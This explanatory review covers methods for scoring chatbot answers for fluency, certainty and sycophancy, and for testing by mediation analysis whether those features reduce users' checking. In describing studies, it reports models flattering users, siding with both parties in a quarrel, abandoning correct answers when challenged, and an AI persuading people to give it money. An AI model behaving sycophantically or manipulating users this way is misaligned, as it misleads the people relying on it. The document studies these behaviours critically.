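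Perplexity depends on word order because a language model assigns each word in the text a probability based on the words before it. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. Suppose four words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. If a rare word with a probability of 1/2,048 replaces the third word, the perplexity rises to 16.

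Text with low perplexity, meaning that a model can predict its words well, isn't always easy for people to read. A model trained on medical papers might assign a high probability to "hemodynamic homeostasis", a phrase many readers would find difficult. Chatbots also tend to choose probable words, so perplexity may not distinguish well between their answers. Low perplexity can also be a sign of confidence. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* uses the perplexity of a model's own answers to estimate the model's confidence in them.

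Cohesion measures estimate how closely sentences are linked. Programs such as Coh-Metrix count connecting words such as "because" and check how often neighbouring sentences share a noun. Neither answer about the credit card has neighbouring sentences that share a noun, so both score zero on that check, although most readers would follow them easily. Software that compares sentences by meaning would probably link "card" to "debt". None of these measures tests whether the reasons support the conclusion, so the answers in which Friedman and colleagues planted a wrong conclusion after sound reasoning would probably score about as well as correct ones.

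### Counting hedges and emphatic phrases

The simplest way to score expressed certainty is to count words from a list. Suppose a program counts *may*, *might*, *could*, *probably*, *perhaps* and *likely* as hedges, and *certainly*, *definitely*, *clearly* and *no doubt* as emphatic. It subtracts the hedges from the emphatic phrases and divides by the number of words. Here are two versions of an answer to someone whose card has an interest-free period:

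*Doubtful:* "Wait until May. As far as I can tell, your card is probably free of interest until then. No doubt the bank will rush to remind you when that ends."

*Firm:* "Wait until May. Your card is free of interest until then. The bank will not remind you when that ends."

| | Doubtful (30 words) | Firm (20 words) |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges, by program | 2 ("May", "probably") | 1 ("May") |
| Emphatic phrases, by program | 1 ("No doubt") | 0 |
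| Program's score per 100 words | −3.3 | −5.0 |
| Hedges, by hand | 2 ("As far as I can tell", "probably") | 0 |
| Emphatic phrases, by hand | 0 | 0 |
| Score by hand per 100 words | −6.7 | 0 |

The program rates the firm answer as less certain. It counts the month "May" as a hedge in both answers, which affects the shorter answer's score more. It also takes "no doubt" literally, although the writer means that the bank won't send a reminder, and it misses "as far as I can tell" because that phrase isn't on the list.

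Precision is the share of the program's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it detects. The program flagged three phrases as hedges in the two answers, but only one was a real hedge, so its precision is one third. It missed one of the two real hedges, so its recall is one half. Software that identifies parts of speech would stop the program from counting the month May as a hedge, and a longer list would catch more phrases. Irony is harder to detect because the words "no doubt" are the same whether the writer is sincere or ironic.

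### Models that rate certainty

A trained classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled, so it can use the words around a phrase. Rathi and colleagues had three people per language label GPT-4o's expressions of certainty as weak, moderate or strong. For each language, they then trained three copies of a small language model, each to reproduce one person's labels, and took the majority vote. The classifiers matched the human labels on 78% of new examples, slightly less often than an average human rater did.

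The labels were uncertain because raters often disagreed. Kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, is 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In this study it was 0.45 for English, 0.37 for Japanese and 0.26 for Mandarin. Raters mostly agreed on which expressions were weak but often disagreed about whether others were moderate or strong. A classifier can't do much better than this, because it has no agreed answer to learn from.

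A score from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions. Some earlier methods relied on human ratings of only 18 phrases, such as "highly likely", so *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected a much larger set. The researchers had four chatbots answer 200 questions at five levels of confidence, and paid crowdworkers to rate 10,000 of the resulting sentences, with five ratings per sentence. For each level, they averaged the ratings from workers who had followed the instructions carefully, and discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from that average. They kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

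They then compared ways of predicting the average human rating. GPT-5, asked to rate each sentence directly, was typically off by about 14 points. A small model trained on human ratings was typically off by about 7, and it scored a whole set of test answers in about a second, compared with 11 minutes for GPT-5.

The filter probably makes these results look better than they are. It removed about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings. Some of those were careless, but others must have come from people who read the sentence differently. Training the small model on ratings that passed the same filter also gave it an advantage over GPT-5. Only 64 of the 1,622 sentences came from the highest level of confidence, so the test is weak evidence of how well either method scores the very assertive answers that matter most for overreliance.

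### ELEPHANT's measures of agreeableness

Word lists can also detect some signs of agreeableness. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that language models used phrases such as "might help" and "sorry to hear" more often than people did when giving advice. But a chatbot can take someone's side without using stock phrases, so the researchers mainly had GPT-4o judge the answers.

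*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version of this method. Three of its measures apply to single answers, and GPT-4o scores each answer 1 or 0 on each measure. **Validation** means showing understanding of the user's feelings or respect for their point of view. **Indirectness** means making suggestions, such as "You might want to try", instead of telling the user what to do. **Framing** means accepting the assumptions in the user's question. A model's score on each measure is the share of its answers that received a 1, minus the share of human answers to the same questions that did.

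| | 11 models, average | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 72% | 22% | 50 points |
| Indirectness | 84% | 21% | 63 points |
| Framing | 88% | 60% | 28 points |

These figures come from 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. Subtracting the human rate makes sense because some sympathy is normal, but the result depends on whose answers are used for comparison. In a second set of questions, the human answers were top comments from the Reddit forum used in the quarrel experiments, and only 7% of them were validating. A model could be much more validating than those commenters but no more validating than a considerate friend.

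By these definitions, the hedged answer about the credit card is indirect ("It may be advisable") and accepts the user's framing, but it isn't validating. The approving answer is validating and also accepts the framing, but its advice is direct ("clear it"). Each answer therefore scores 1 on two of the three measures, and a study that added up the scores would rate them equally sycophantic.

Indirectness also overlaps with expressed certainty, because the word "might" can make an answer count as both less certain and more sycophantic. If a study found that indirect answers led people to check less, it would be hard to say whether agreeableness was the reason, since hedging should make them check more.

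The fourth measure, **moral sycophancy**, compares a model's answers to both sides of a quarrel. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's point of view. On average, models told both people they weren't at fault in 48% of cases. Nobody has to decide who was right to use this measure, because a consistent adviser shouldn't clear both sides.

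Low scores on this measure can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cleared both sides in only 15% of cases, but in 51% of cases it failed at least once to give either of the two permitted verdicts. GPT-4o may also have made the person at fault more sympathetic when it rewrote the posts, so some models may have been responding to a changed story.

### Whether a model gives way to the user

Answer-flipping tests measure whether a model changes its answer when challenged. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, took multiple-choice questions on which two models disagreed and gave one model the other's answer as an objection from the user. Some objections were formal, with full, partial or no reasoning, and others were casual, such as "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." Models were more likely to accept an objection that included reasoning, even if the reasoning was wrong.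 Casual objections also swayed them more than formal ones, even when the casual objections gave little or no justification.

For comparison, the researchers also showed models both answers side by side and asked them to pick the better one. Models accepted the rival answer less often in this setup than when a user raised it as an objection. The arguments were the same, so their quality can't explain the difference. But a user's objection also comes after the model has answered, so the order may explain part of the difference.

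The rate at which a model changes its answers isn't enough to identify sycophancy, because changing a wrong answer is good. Suppose two models each start with half of their answers right. One changes 50% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, while the other changes 10% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Both change half of their answers, but the first can't improve on 50% correct, while the second can reach 90%. Kim and Khashabi therefore calculate separate rates for answers that were initially right and wrong. In *SycoBench-600*, Sinha (2026) found that models willing to change an answer don't necessarily do so selectively.

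This solution works only if the question has a right answer. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) offer a solution for questions without one, such as whether an action was moral. They start from the fact that a user's opinion can be evidence. If someone says a neighbour's behaviour was rude, a reasonable adviser might well become slightly more inclined to think it was.

BASIL compares the probabilities a model gives in three conditions: the question contains no opinion, an opinion from a named third person, or the same opinion from the user. The shift from the first condition to the second shows how much the model treats any opinion as evidence. Any further shift when the opinion is the user's counts as sycophancy. The table gives the shifts in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*).

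| Model | Adding a third person's opinion | Making it the user's opinion | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

GPT-4o mini's answers shifted by 0.40, enough to move a probability from 50% to 60%, but most of that shift also occurred when the opinion was someone else's. A test that only compared answers with and without the user's opinion would attribute the whole shift to sycophancy. Llama 3.2 3B's answers did not shift in response to a third person's opinion, but they moved substantially towards the user's, enough to move a probability from 50% to 65%.

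BASIL's second measure is whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. The researchers also ask the model how likely the outcome was before the evidence, how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true, and how likely it would be if the outcome were false. Suppose the model answers 50%, 60% and 30%. By Bayes' theorem, its probability after the evidence should be (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3), or 67%. If it says 60% and then moves to 65% after hearing the user's opinion, sycophancy has accidentally brought it closer to the consistent answer. Atwell and colleagues found this pattern in models that had reacted too little to the evidence, but sycophancy generally increased the errors of models that had reacted too much.

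The comparison with a third person isn't perfect. Users often know more about their own situation than a stranger does, so giving their opinion extra weight can be reasonable. Atwell and colleagues also point out that someone who mentions only one outside opinion may be hinting that they share it. The third-person results would then include some sycophancy.

ELEPHANT's moral measure, answer-flipping tests and BASIL all compare several replies, so they can measure a model's agreeableness but not that of a single answer. A researcher studying whether an answer's agreeableness affected its reader needs a measure that scores individual answers, such as the validation or framing score.

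### Checking the scores against human labels

Researchers validate an automatic score by comparing it with people's labels for a sample of answers. For ELEPHANT, three people who knew the project labelled 150 answers for each single-answer measure.

| | Agreement between people (kappa) | Agreement of GPT-4o with their majority | The same, as kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 0.72 | 88% | 0.69 |
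| Indirectness | 0.70 | 83% | 0.65 |
| Framing | 0.74 | 85% | 0.70 |

Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could have. For framing, if chance alone would produce 50% agreement, kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. These are good results for such subjective labels. But the three people had discussed their disagreements after a pilot round, so ordinary readers would probably agree less.

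A judge that is right 85% of the time can still be wrong about most of the answers it flags. Suppose 10 of 100 human answers are validating, and the judge is right about 85% of the validating answers and 85% of the others. It correctly flags 8.5 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 13.5 of the other 90. Its recall is 85%, but its precision is only 39%, and it reports a rate of 22% instead of 10%. If 90 of 100 chatbot answers are validating, it reports 78% instead of 90%. The difference between chatbots and people then appears to be 56 percentage points instead of 80, so these errors make the two look more alike than they are.

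Some of GPT-4o's errors followed a pattern. It sometimes flagged an answer as validating because the answer told the user that empathy towards others is important. It also counted comments on the user's uncertainty as uncertainty in the answer, and advice to ask someone questions as a challenge to the user's own assumptions. A chatbot that often gives such advice would get the wrong score no matter how many of its answers GPT-4o scored.

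The choice of judge can greatly affect the results. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) repeated an answer-flipping test with two models grading the same set of answers, and one flagged 93 while the other flagged 40. Judge models can also favour longer answers or text they wrote themselves. In ELEPHANT, GPT-4o judged its own answers as well as those of other models, but Cheng and colleagues found that other judges gave similar scores.

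*Beyond Small Talk* (2026) replaces ELEPHANT's single judge with a majority vote of three models. If each model were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But if all three mislabel "Empathy is important" as sympathy for the user, the majority vote will be wrong too.

### Whether the scores measure sycophancy or tact

Even if a judge matches human labels, those labels may not measure what the researcher cares about. For example, GPT-4o's instructions for validation cover only whether an answer is emotionally validating, not whether validation was appropriate.

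Pulipaka and colleagues tested this by having a model answer 50 of ELEPHANT's questions in six styles. In five of them, they told it to reach a conclusion the evidence supported. In the sixth, it praised and agreed with the user regardless. The table shows the share of answers each measure flagged.

| Style of answer | Validation | Indirectness | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and warm | 94% | 10% | 70% |
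| Sound and cold | 8% | 0% | 76% |
| Sound, as direct instructions | 18% | 0% | 80% |
| Sound, as hedged options | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Sound, working within the user's goal | 42% | 8% | 96% |
| Flattering agreement | 100% | 16% | 96% |

The validation score mostly measured warmth, and the indirectness score measured hedging. Framing scores were high for every style, and no higher for flattery than for sound advice that worked within the user's goal. The researchers' own judge, whose rules also cover whether agreement is justified, flagged 82% of the flattering answers and at most 10% of the others. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers wrote both the judge's rules and the instructions for the answers.

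They also had a model write 200 answers designed to score well on ELEPHANT, with no sympathy, no hedges and frequent challenges to the user. Only 2.5% of these counted as validating, but 56.5% failed the researchers' separate test of whether an answer acknowledges what the user has said. One answer to a user who loses patience with slow learners began with an order to stop treating their own speed "as the standard for everyone else".

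ELEPHANT's scores may still be useful for studying deliberation, because warmth might lead people to check advice less even when it is sound. But a researcher who finds such an effect using the validation score should attribute it to warmth rather than sycophancy.

### Changing one feature without changing others

Removing the hedges from an answer also makes it shorter and easier to read. The hedged answer about the credit card becomes: "Yes. The interest that card issuers charge is higher than the interest that savings accounts pay, so clearing the debt will leave you better off. It is advisable to retain some money for emergencies." This version has 34 words instead of 40, and its Flesch score is 63 instead of 60. An experimenter could add six words to restore the length, but they would either add information or make the answer wordier.

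Changing a model's tone can change its verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) studied **receptiveness**, wording that shows a willingness to consider someone else's view, for example by acknowledging it or hedging one's own. The researchers gave models two accounts of the same quarrel, one told by the user in the first person and one told neutrally in the third person, and compared how much blame the models assigned. A score of 0.5 means the user's involvement made no difference on balance, and higher scores mean it tended to reduce the blame.

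With no instructions, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47. When the researchers told it to be more receptive, it scored 0.56, which means it favoured the user 12 percentage points more often than it disfavoured them. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score rose from 0.49 to 0.54. An experimenter who used such an instruction to vary tone would therefore also have varied agreement.

The researchers avoided most of this by having each model write its answer first, then revise the wording while keeping the verdict. Both models became much more receptive, but their scores hardly changed (0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini).

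Isley and colleagues also had a model rewrite Reddit comments that told people they were in the wrong. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewritten comments scored as considerably more sycophantic on ELEPHANT's measures and a similar measure of positivity. For an experiment with readers, they chose answers of 50 to 300 words, and the rewritten versions differed in length from the originals by less than seven words on average. They acknowledge that fluency may still have changed.

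A template gives more control. In another test, Pulipaka and colleagues built pairs of answers, each 90 to 140 words long, with the same warm opening and reasoning, and changed only the conclusion. However, their example of a conclusion that sides with the user includes "You are an incredible parent", which adds praise as well as agreement.

The smallest edits are the easiest to control. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, two versions of an answer differed only in an opening expression of doubt. This works for certainty because a few words can change it, but changing only the first few words of a long answer can't make it more readable or make it agree with the user. For those features, researchers can score every version on all three features and on length, and report what else changed. They can also use several pairs of answers in which the unwanted changes vary in direction,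 so that some of the more readable versions are longer and others are shorter.

### Text scores and readers' impressions

Isley and colleagues compared automatic scores for receptiveness with human ratings of 2,860 texts. Scores from a program that counted words and phrases had a correlation of 0.34 with the ratings, and scores from a language model that assessed similar features had a correlation of 0.48. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for about 12% and 23% of the variation in ratings. Most of the variation therefore had other sources, including differences between raters.

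Readers can also value what a text score counts as a fault. In Isley and colleagues' experiment, 200 people compared original answers with more receptive versions that reached the same verdict. They rated the receptive versions of Reddit comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the difference was only 0.13 points for chatbot answers, which were already more receptive. People who thought the user was in the wrong also preferred the receptive versions, so siding with the user doesn't fully explain the preference. The researchers didn't ask whether the answers seemed sycophantic.

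A certainty scale that runs from hedged to emphatic puts plain answers in the middle, although Rathi and colleagues' participants tended to rely on plain answers most. Rates per 100 words can also mislead. A single "I'm not sure" at the start of an answer gives 5 hedges per 100 words if the answer is 20 words long, but 0.5 if it is 200. Readers of the longer answer may notice the doubt just as much, or may have forgotten it by the end.

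A text score is also the same for everyone who reads the answer. An experiment with two versions of one answer has only two text scores, however many people take part. Readers of the same version will still differ in how easy, certain or agreeable they find it.

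## Statistical tests of mediation

People who read the same chatbot answer often differ in how easy they find it. Mediation analysis uses these differences, together with the differences between versions of an answer, to estimate how much of an answer's effect on users' checking comes from how easy the answer seems. The analysis is quick to run, but it relies on an assumption that random assignment doesn't guarantee. If that assumption is false, the analysis can show an indirect effect that doesn't exist.

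### Two regressions and a product

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to one of two chatbots that make the same claims, one in smooth prose and the other in awkward prose. They ask how easy the answer was to read, then record how many seconds people spend checking it. Let T be 1 for the smooth chatbot and 0 for the awkward one, M the rating of fluency, and Y the checking time. The analysis consists of two regressions:

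M = constant + *a*T + error

Y = constant + *c′*T + *b*M + error

The coefficient *a* is the difference in average rating between the two chatbots, and *b* is the difference in checking time between people who used the same chatbot but gave ratings one point apart. The direct effect, *c′*, is the difference in checking time between the chatbots among people who gave the same rating. Multiplying *a* by *b* gives the estimated indirect effect, and adding *c′* gives the total effect.

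The product *a* × *b* could differ from zero by chance, so researchers usually calculate a bootstrap interval. A program draws a new sample of the same size from the participants, with some people appearing several times and others not at all, and recalculates *a* × *b*. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the products form the interval. This method suits products because their estimates tend to have a lopsided distribution. If the interval excludes zero, researchers generally report mediation.

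An older procedure, which Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986, also required a significant total effect. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, point out that this requirement is unnecessary, because a direct and an indirect effect can cancel each other out.

### The indirect effect for one reader

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto define the indirect effect without any regression, by comparing what the same person would do in different circumstances. Suppose a woman would spend 60 seconds checking the awkward answer and 50 seconds checking the smooth one. Now imagine that she reads the smooth answer, but it feels only as easy as the awkward one would have felt, and she spends 53 seconds checking it. If Y(t, m) is her checking time with chatbot t and impression m, and M(t) is the impression that chatbot t would give her,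 then:

Indirect effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) = 50 − 53 = −3 seconds

Direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) = 53 − 60 = −7 seconds

No experiment can observe the 53 seconds, because nobody reads the smooth answer with the impression that the awkward one would have given them. An experiment also measures only the 50 or the 60 seconds for each person, but random assignment makes up for that by providing two comparable groups.

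Researchers therefore have to assume what statisticians call sequential ignorability. The first part of this assumption is that the choice of chatbot is as good as random, which random assignment ensures. The second is that the fluency rating is also as good as random among people who used the same chatbot and had the same measured characteristics beforehand, so nothing unmeasured may affect both the rating and the checking time. *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* (2012) stresses that experimenters can't enforce this second part, even by randomising.

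An experiment that randomises only the text reveals very little about the mediator unless we assume that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) considers the case where the mediator and the outcome each have two values, such as "easy" or "not easy" and "checked" or "didn't check". It shows that, without this assumption, the range of indirect effects consistent with such an experiment always includes zero, so the experiment can't show whether the impression of ease makes people check less or more.

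### A false positive in a randomised experiment

Suppose a smooth chatbot cuts checking time by 10 seconds on average and raises rated fluency by 0.8 points, but the impression of fluency has no effect on checking. The chatbot then reduces checking in some other way, perhaps because its answers mention fewer complications.

People also differ in how much they trust AI. Each extra unit of trust raises the fluency rating by 1 point and cuts checking by 5 seconds, whichever chatbot the person uses. Trust has a variance of 1, and other differences between people add another 1 to the variance of the ratings.

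Among people who used the same chatbot, half of the variance in ratings therefore comes from trust. Someone whose rating is one point above average has, on average, half a unit more trust, and so spends 2.5 seconds less on checking. The regression gives *b* = −2.5 and an indirect effect of 0.8 × −2.5 = −2 seconds, even though fluency has no effect on checking.

| | True effect | Estimate from the regressions |
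|---|---|---|
| Through the impression of fluency | 0 seconds | −2 seconds |
| In other ways | −10 seconds | −8 seconds |
| Total | −10 seconds | −10 seconds |

The estimated direct effect is wrong too, because it compares people who gave the two chatbots the same rating but differ in how trusting they are. Those who used the awkward chatbot gave that rating without the 0.8-point boost from smooth prose, so they must be more trusting on average, by 0.4 units. This extra trust reduces their checking by 2 seconds, so the estimated gap between the chatbots is 8 seconds instead of 10.

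Researchers couldn't detect this mistake from a bootstrap interval. If other differences between people add variation in checking time with a standard deviation of 10 seconds, an experiment with 400 participants would typically give an interval of about −2.9 to −1.1 seconds. With 40,000 participants, the interval would be about −2.1 to −1.9 seconds, making the researchers even more confident in an effect that doesn't exist.

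Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains the same problem with an experiment in which weekly quizzes might improve students' grades by making them study more. Students who love maths also study more, but they do better for other reasons too, so the analysis overstates how much of the quizzes' effect comes from studying. In his simulation, the analysis attributed the whole effect to a mediator that carried none of it. He thinks the problem probably affects the vast majority of published mediation analyses.

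Measuring trust in AI before the experiment and adding it to both regressions would reduce the bias. If the measure were perfect, *b* would be zero, as it should be. If half of the variation in the measure were error, the estimated indirect effect would shrink only from −2 to −1.3 seconds.

Other impressions of the answer cause a harder problem. The smooth chatbot may also seem more certain, and people who find an answer certain may both rate it as more fluent and check it less. Researchers can't solve this just by controlling for perceived certainty, because the chatbot itself changed that perception. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto's assumption rules out such variables even when researchers have measured them. Since the three features tend to occur together, a study that tests only one of them as a mediator will often have this problem.

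### How much hidden influence would explain a result

Sensitivity analysis shows how far the assumption could be wrong before a conclusion changes. In the version that Imai, Keele and Yamamoto propose, ρ (rho) is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on the mediator and the unmeasured influences on the outcome. If the assumption holds, ρ is zero. The data can't reveal its true value, but researchers can calculate what the indirect effect would be for each possible value. For the two chatbots, the results are:

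| Assumed value of ρ | Indirect effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 seconds |
| −0.1 | −1.4 seconds |
| −0.2 | −0.8 seconds |
| −0.32 | 0 seconds |
| −0.4 | +0.6 seconds |

The true value of ρ here is −0.32, but the researchers wouldn't know that. To judge whether such a value is plausible, they can use the fact that ρ² is the share of the unexplained variation in ratings that the hidden variable accounts for, multiplied by the corresponding share for checking time. Trust in AI accounts for 50% and 20%, so ρ² is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If a rough measure of trust already accounted for a good part of the variation in both, a value of −0.32 would be plausible.

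Imai, Keele and Yamamoto applied the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched a news story that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. Students who saw the public order version were on average 0.54 points less tolerant of the Klan, and their greater concern for public order appeared to account for 0.51 points of that difference. The estimated indirect effect would disappear only if ρ were about −0.68, so the result is fairly robust.

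The likely direction of the hidden influence also matters. Conservative students might have been both more concerned about public order and more sympathetic to the Klan, which would make ρ positive and the true indirect effect larger than the estimate. In studies of chatbots, by contrast, trust in AI probably makes answers seem better and also reduces checking, which biases results towards false positives.

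The method covers only hidden characteristics that people had before the experiment, so it leaves out impressions that the chatbot created, such as perceived certainty in a study of fluency.

### Published mediation analyses

The clearest published result also shows why the order of measurement matters. In two German experiments, people read a conversation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. One experiment, with 1,059 participants, attributed the same information to either an AI chatbot or a human scientist. Participants then rated the source's objectivity and trustworthiness, and the information's credibility.

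People thought the scientist was more objective, by 0.18 in standardised units, and those who saw more objectivity also found the information much more credible (0.86). When the researchers added objectivity to the regression, the effect of the source on credibility fell from 0.16 to 0.01, which they called full mediation.

The ratings of objectivity and credibility came from the same questionnaire, though, so the data don't show that people judged objectivity first. The published figures imply that if the researchers had treated credibility as the mediator instead, it would have appeared to account for about three quarters of the effect on objectivity. People may just have thought better of the scientist in every respect.

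In the other experiment, 508 people read the chatbot's answers, and half of them first saw a disclaimer about its unknown data sources. Objectivity was again very strongly related to credibility (0.81), but the disclaimer lowered perceived objectivity by only 0.09. A strong relation between mediator and outcome therefore doesn't mean that the indirect effect is large. Neither experiment measured whether anyone checked the information.

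Researchers can measure the mediator from users' messages instead of ratings. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations in which 152 people discussed political issues with a chatbot tutor. They measured how much of the chatbot's text was explanation, and counted words such as "think", "understand" and "realize" in users' messages as signs of insight. People became more confident in their knowledge when the chatbot explained more, and users' insight appeared to mediate part of this effect (z = 2.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96).

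These counts are crude, because "I think so" counts as insight even if the user has stopped thinking. The researchers also didn't assign the amount of explanation at random. A curious user probably asks more questions, so gets more explanation, and also writes more words about thinking. Furniturewala and colleagues therefore describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

For knowledge, the researchers tested a broader measure of users' cognitive engagement, based on words that express reasoning, doubt or certainty. The indirect effect through engagement was negative (z = −2.25), which means either that users were less engaged when the chatbot explained more, or that more engaged users learned less. Both possibilities count against the researchers' conclusion that explanation helps people learn by keeping them engaged. The first would fit the idea that chatbots' explanations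 reduce deliberation.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, measured the possible mediators at a better time, before the attempt at persuasion. Some of their 274 participants played the part of a language model going through training, and others watched a video about the history of AI. All of them then rated their understanding of AI and their trust in it. Next, an AI tried to persuade them to donate to charity, to give the AI money for no good reason or to book a particular hotel.

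The role-playing tutorial reduced the odds of persuasion by 42% and raised people's ratings of their own understanding (0.27 in standardised units). But those ratings had almost no relation to whether the AI persuaded people (−0.04), so the estimated indirect effect through understanding was −0.01. The indirect effect through trust was also close to zero, because the tutorial didn't change trust any more than the video did.

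People gave these ratings before the AI tried to persuade them, so its success or failure can't have influenced the ratings. The tutorial may still have worked by improving people's understanding, if they were poor judges of how well they understood. The tutorial's effect was also only just significant (p = 0.045), which leaves little for a mediator to explain.

### Analyses of two features at once

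None of these analyses compares perceived fluency, perceived certainty and agreeableness as mediators. Some experiments have varied two properties of an answer, but usually not two of these three. For example, Cheng and colleagues crossed agreement with warmth, both parts of agreeableness, and Steyvers and colleagues crossed stated certainty with length, which isn't the same as fluency.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) come closer, partly by accident, in *Personalized to Persuade*. They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should approve the budget that experts recommended for the risks of a flood barrier. An assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. With some participants it was warm, using greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". With some, it also explained its points through analogies with their work, studies or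 hobbies. The arguments were the same for everyone.

The assistant that used neither warmth nor personal analogies did most to lower people's confidence in the experts. Adding only warmth or only personal analogies made it about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale. The assistant that used both was about as persuasive as the one that used neither. Trust accounted for almost none of these effects. The total effect of warmth was −0.157 in standardised units, of which −0.007 passed through trust. Yazan and colleagues measured trust after people had made their decisions, and they acknowledge that this prevents any firm conclusion about trust as a mechanism.

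Warmth and personal analogies also made the answers easier to read, and the analogies added about 21 words. When Yazan and colleagues added readability and length to the regression, neither warmth alone nor analogies alone had a significant effect. Readability might therefore explain some of the results, but that would mean easier answers were less persuasive, contrary to the fluency theory. As they point out, their analysis can't separate the effects of warmth and readability, because readability changed whenever warmth did.

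*Lost Before Translation* has the same problem with fluency and certainty, because the AI rewriting changed both. A regression can't reliably separate the effects of two features that always change together, so the experimenter has to vary them independently when writing the answers.

### Stronger designs

Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, warn that even experiments can't overcome some threats to conclusions about mediators. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, recommend relying less on measured mediators and more on experimental design. In their approach, which they call implicit mediation analysis, researchers compare several versions of the treatment.

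Researchers could start with an answer that is fluent, certain and in agreement with the user, then write one version that is awkward, one that hedges and one that disagrees. If hedging restores most of the checking that the original answer led users to skip, the certain wording caused most of that loss, though not necessarily by making the answer seem certain.

Testing every combination of features also shows whether the effect of one depends on another. In the flood barrier experiment, warmth reduced persuasion by about 7 points when the answer contained no personal analogies. The same estimates imply that warmth increased persuasion by about 4 points when the answer did contain them. Testing warmth in only one of these settings would have been misleading.

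Comparing only two levels of a feature may also hide its effect. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports ratings of replies that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Perceived sycophancy rose with the level of validation, but trust did not follow a straight line, and the researchers suggest that moderate validation may have produced the most trust. If trust averaged 3 for criticism, 4 for mild agreement and 3 for flattery, a study that compared only criticism with flattery would find no effect on trust. The estimated indirect effect through trust would be zero, even if trust strongly affected how much users checked the answers.

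Researchers can also try to change the mediator itself. In Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto's parallel design, they randomise only the text for some participants, and both the text and the mediator for the others. If smooth prose reduces checking in the first group but not when the impression of ease is held constant, that impression probably plays a part.

Researchers can't set a person's impression to an exact value, so they may have to settle for encouraging it. The encouragement must affect checking only through that impression. Telling people that a chatbot's confident tone means nothing might break this condition by making them suspicious of everything it says.

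Multiplying average effects can give the wrong indirect effect even if the encouragement works perfectly. Suppose smooth prose raises the impression of ease by 2 points for half of the readers, but ease doesn't affect how long they spend checking. For the other half, smooth prose doesn't change their impression of ease, but each additional point of ease would reduce checking by 2 seconds. The average effects are 1 point of ease and −1 second per point, so their product is −1 second, although the true indirect effect is zero for every reader.

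Changing a possible mediator is still a useful test, because the outcome may not change with it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a paper on health information, reports that messages about the risks of language models clearly lowered trust in them but made no significant difference to how confident people were in deciding when to rely on one. That confidence was fairly high in every group, and the study didn't measure whether people checked answers, so trust might still affect checking.

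### A study of all three features

A study that combined these designs could give each participant eight practical questions, such as whether to use savings to pay off a credit card. A chatbot would answer each question, and participants could then check the answer against a folder of documents before making their final choice. Keeping the documents inside the study would let the researchers record most of the checking. Two of the eight answers would be wrong, so the researchers could also measure overreliance.

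The researchers would vary the three features as follows:

| Feature | Versions | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Short, common words or long, rare ones | Claims, order and number of words |
| Expressed certainty | An opening that admits doubt, or a neutral opening of equal length | The rest of the answer |
| Agreement | The answer supports the option the participant hopes is right, or the other option | The whole text |

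To vary agreement without changing the text, the researchers would promise each participant a small bonus if a randomly chosen option turned out to be correct. Participants couldn't affect this bonus, but they would hope that option was correct. They would also earn money for choosing correctly themselves. The answers would contain no praise or warmth, because testing those would need a separate experiment.

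Agreement could vary from question to question, and one of the two wrong answers would support the option the participant hoped for. Fluency and certainty would stay the same for each participant, because doubt about one answer can make people warier of the next. Each question would need its own set of versions so that the results didn't depend on one well-written pair. A separate group of readers would rate the versions beforehand to check that admitting doubt made an answer seem less certain without making it seem harder to read.

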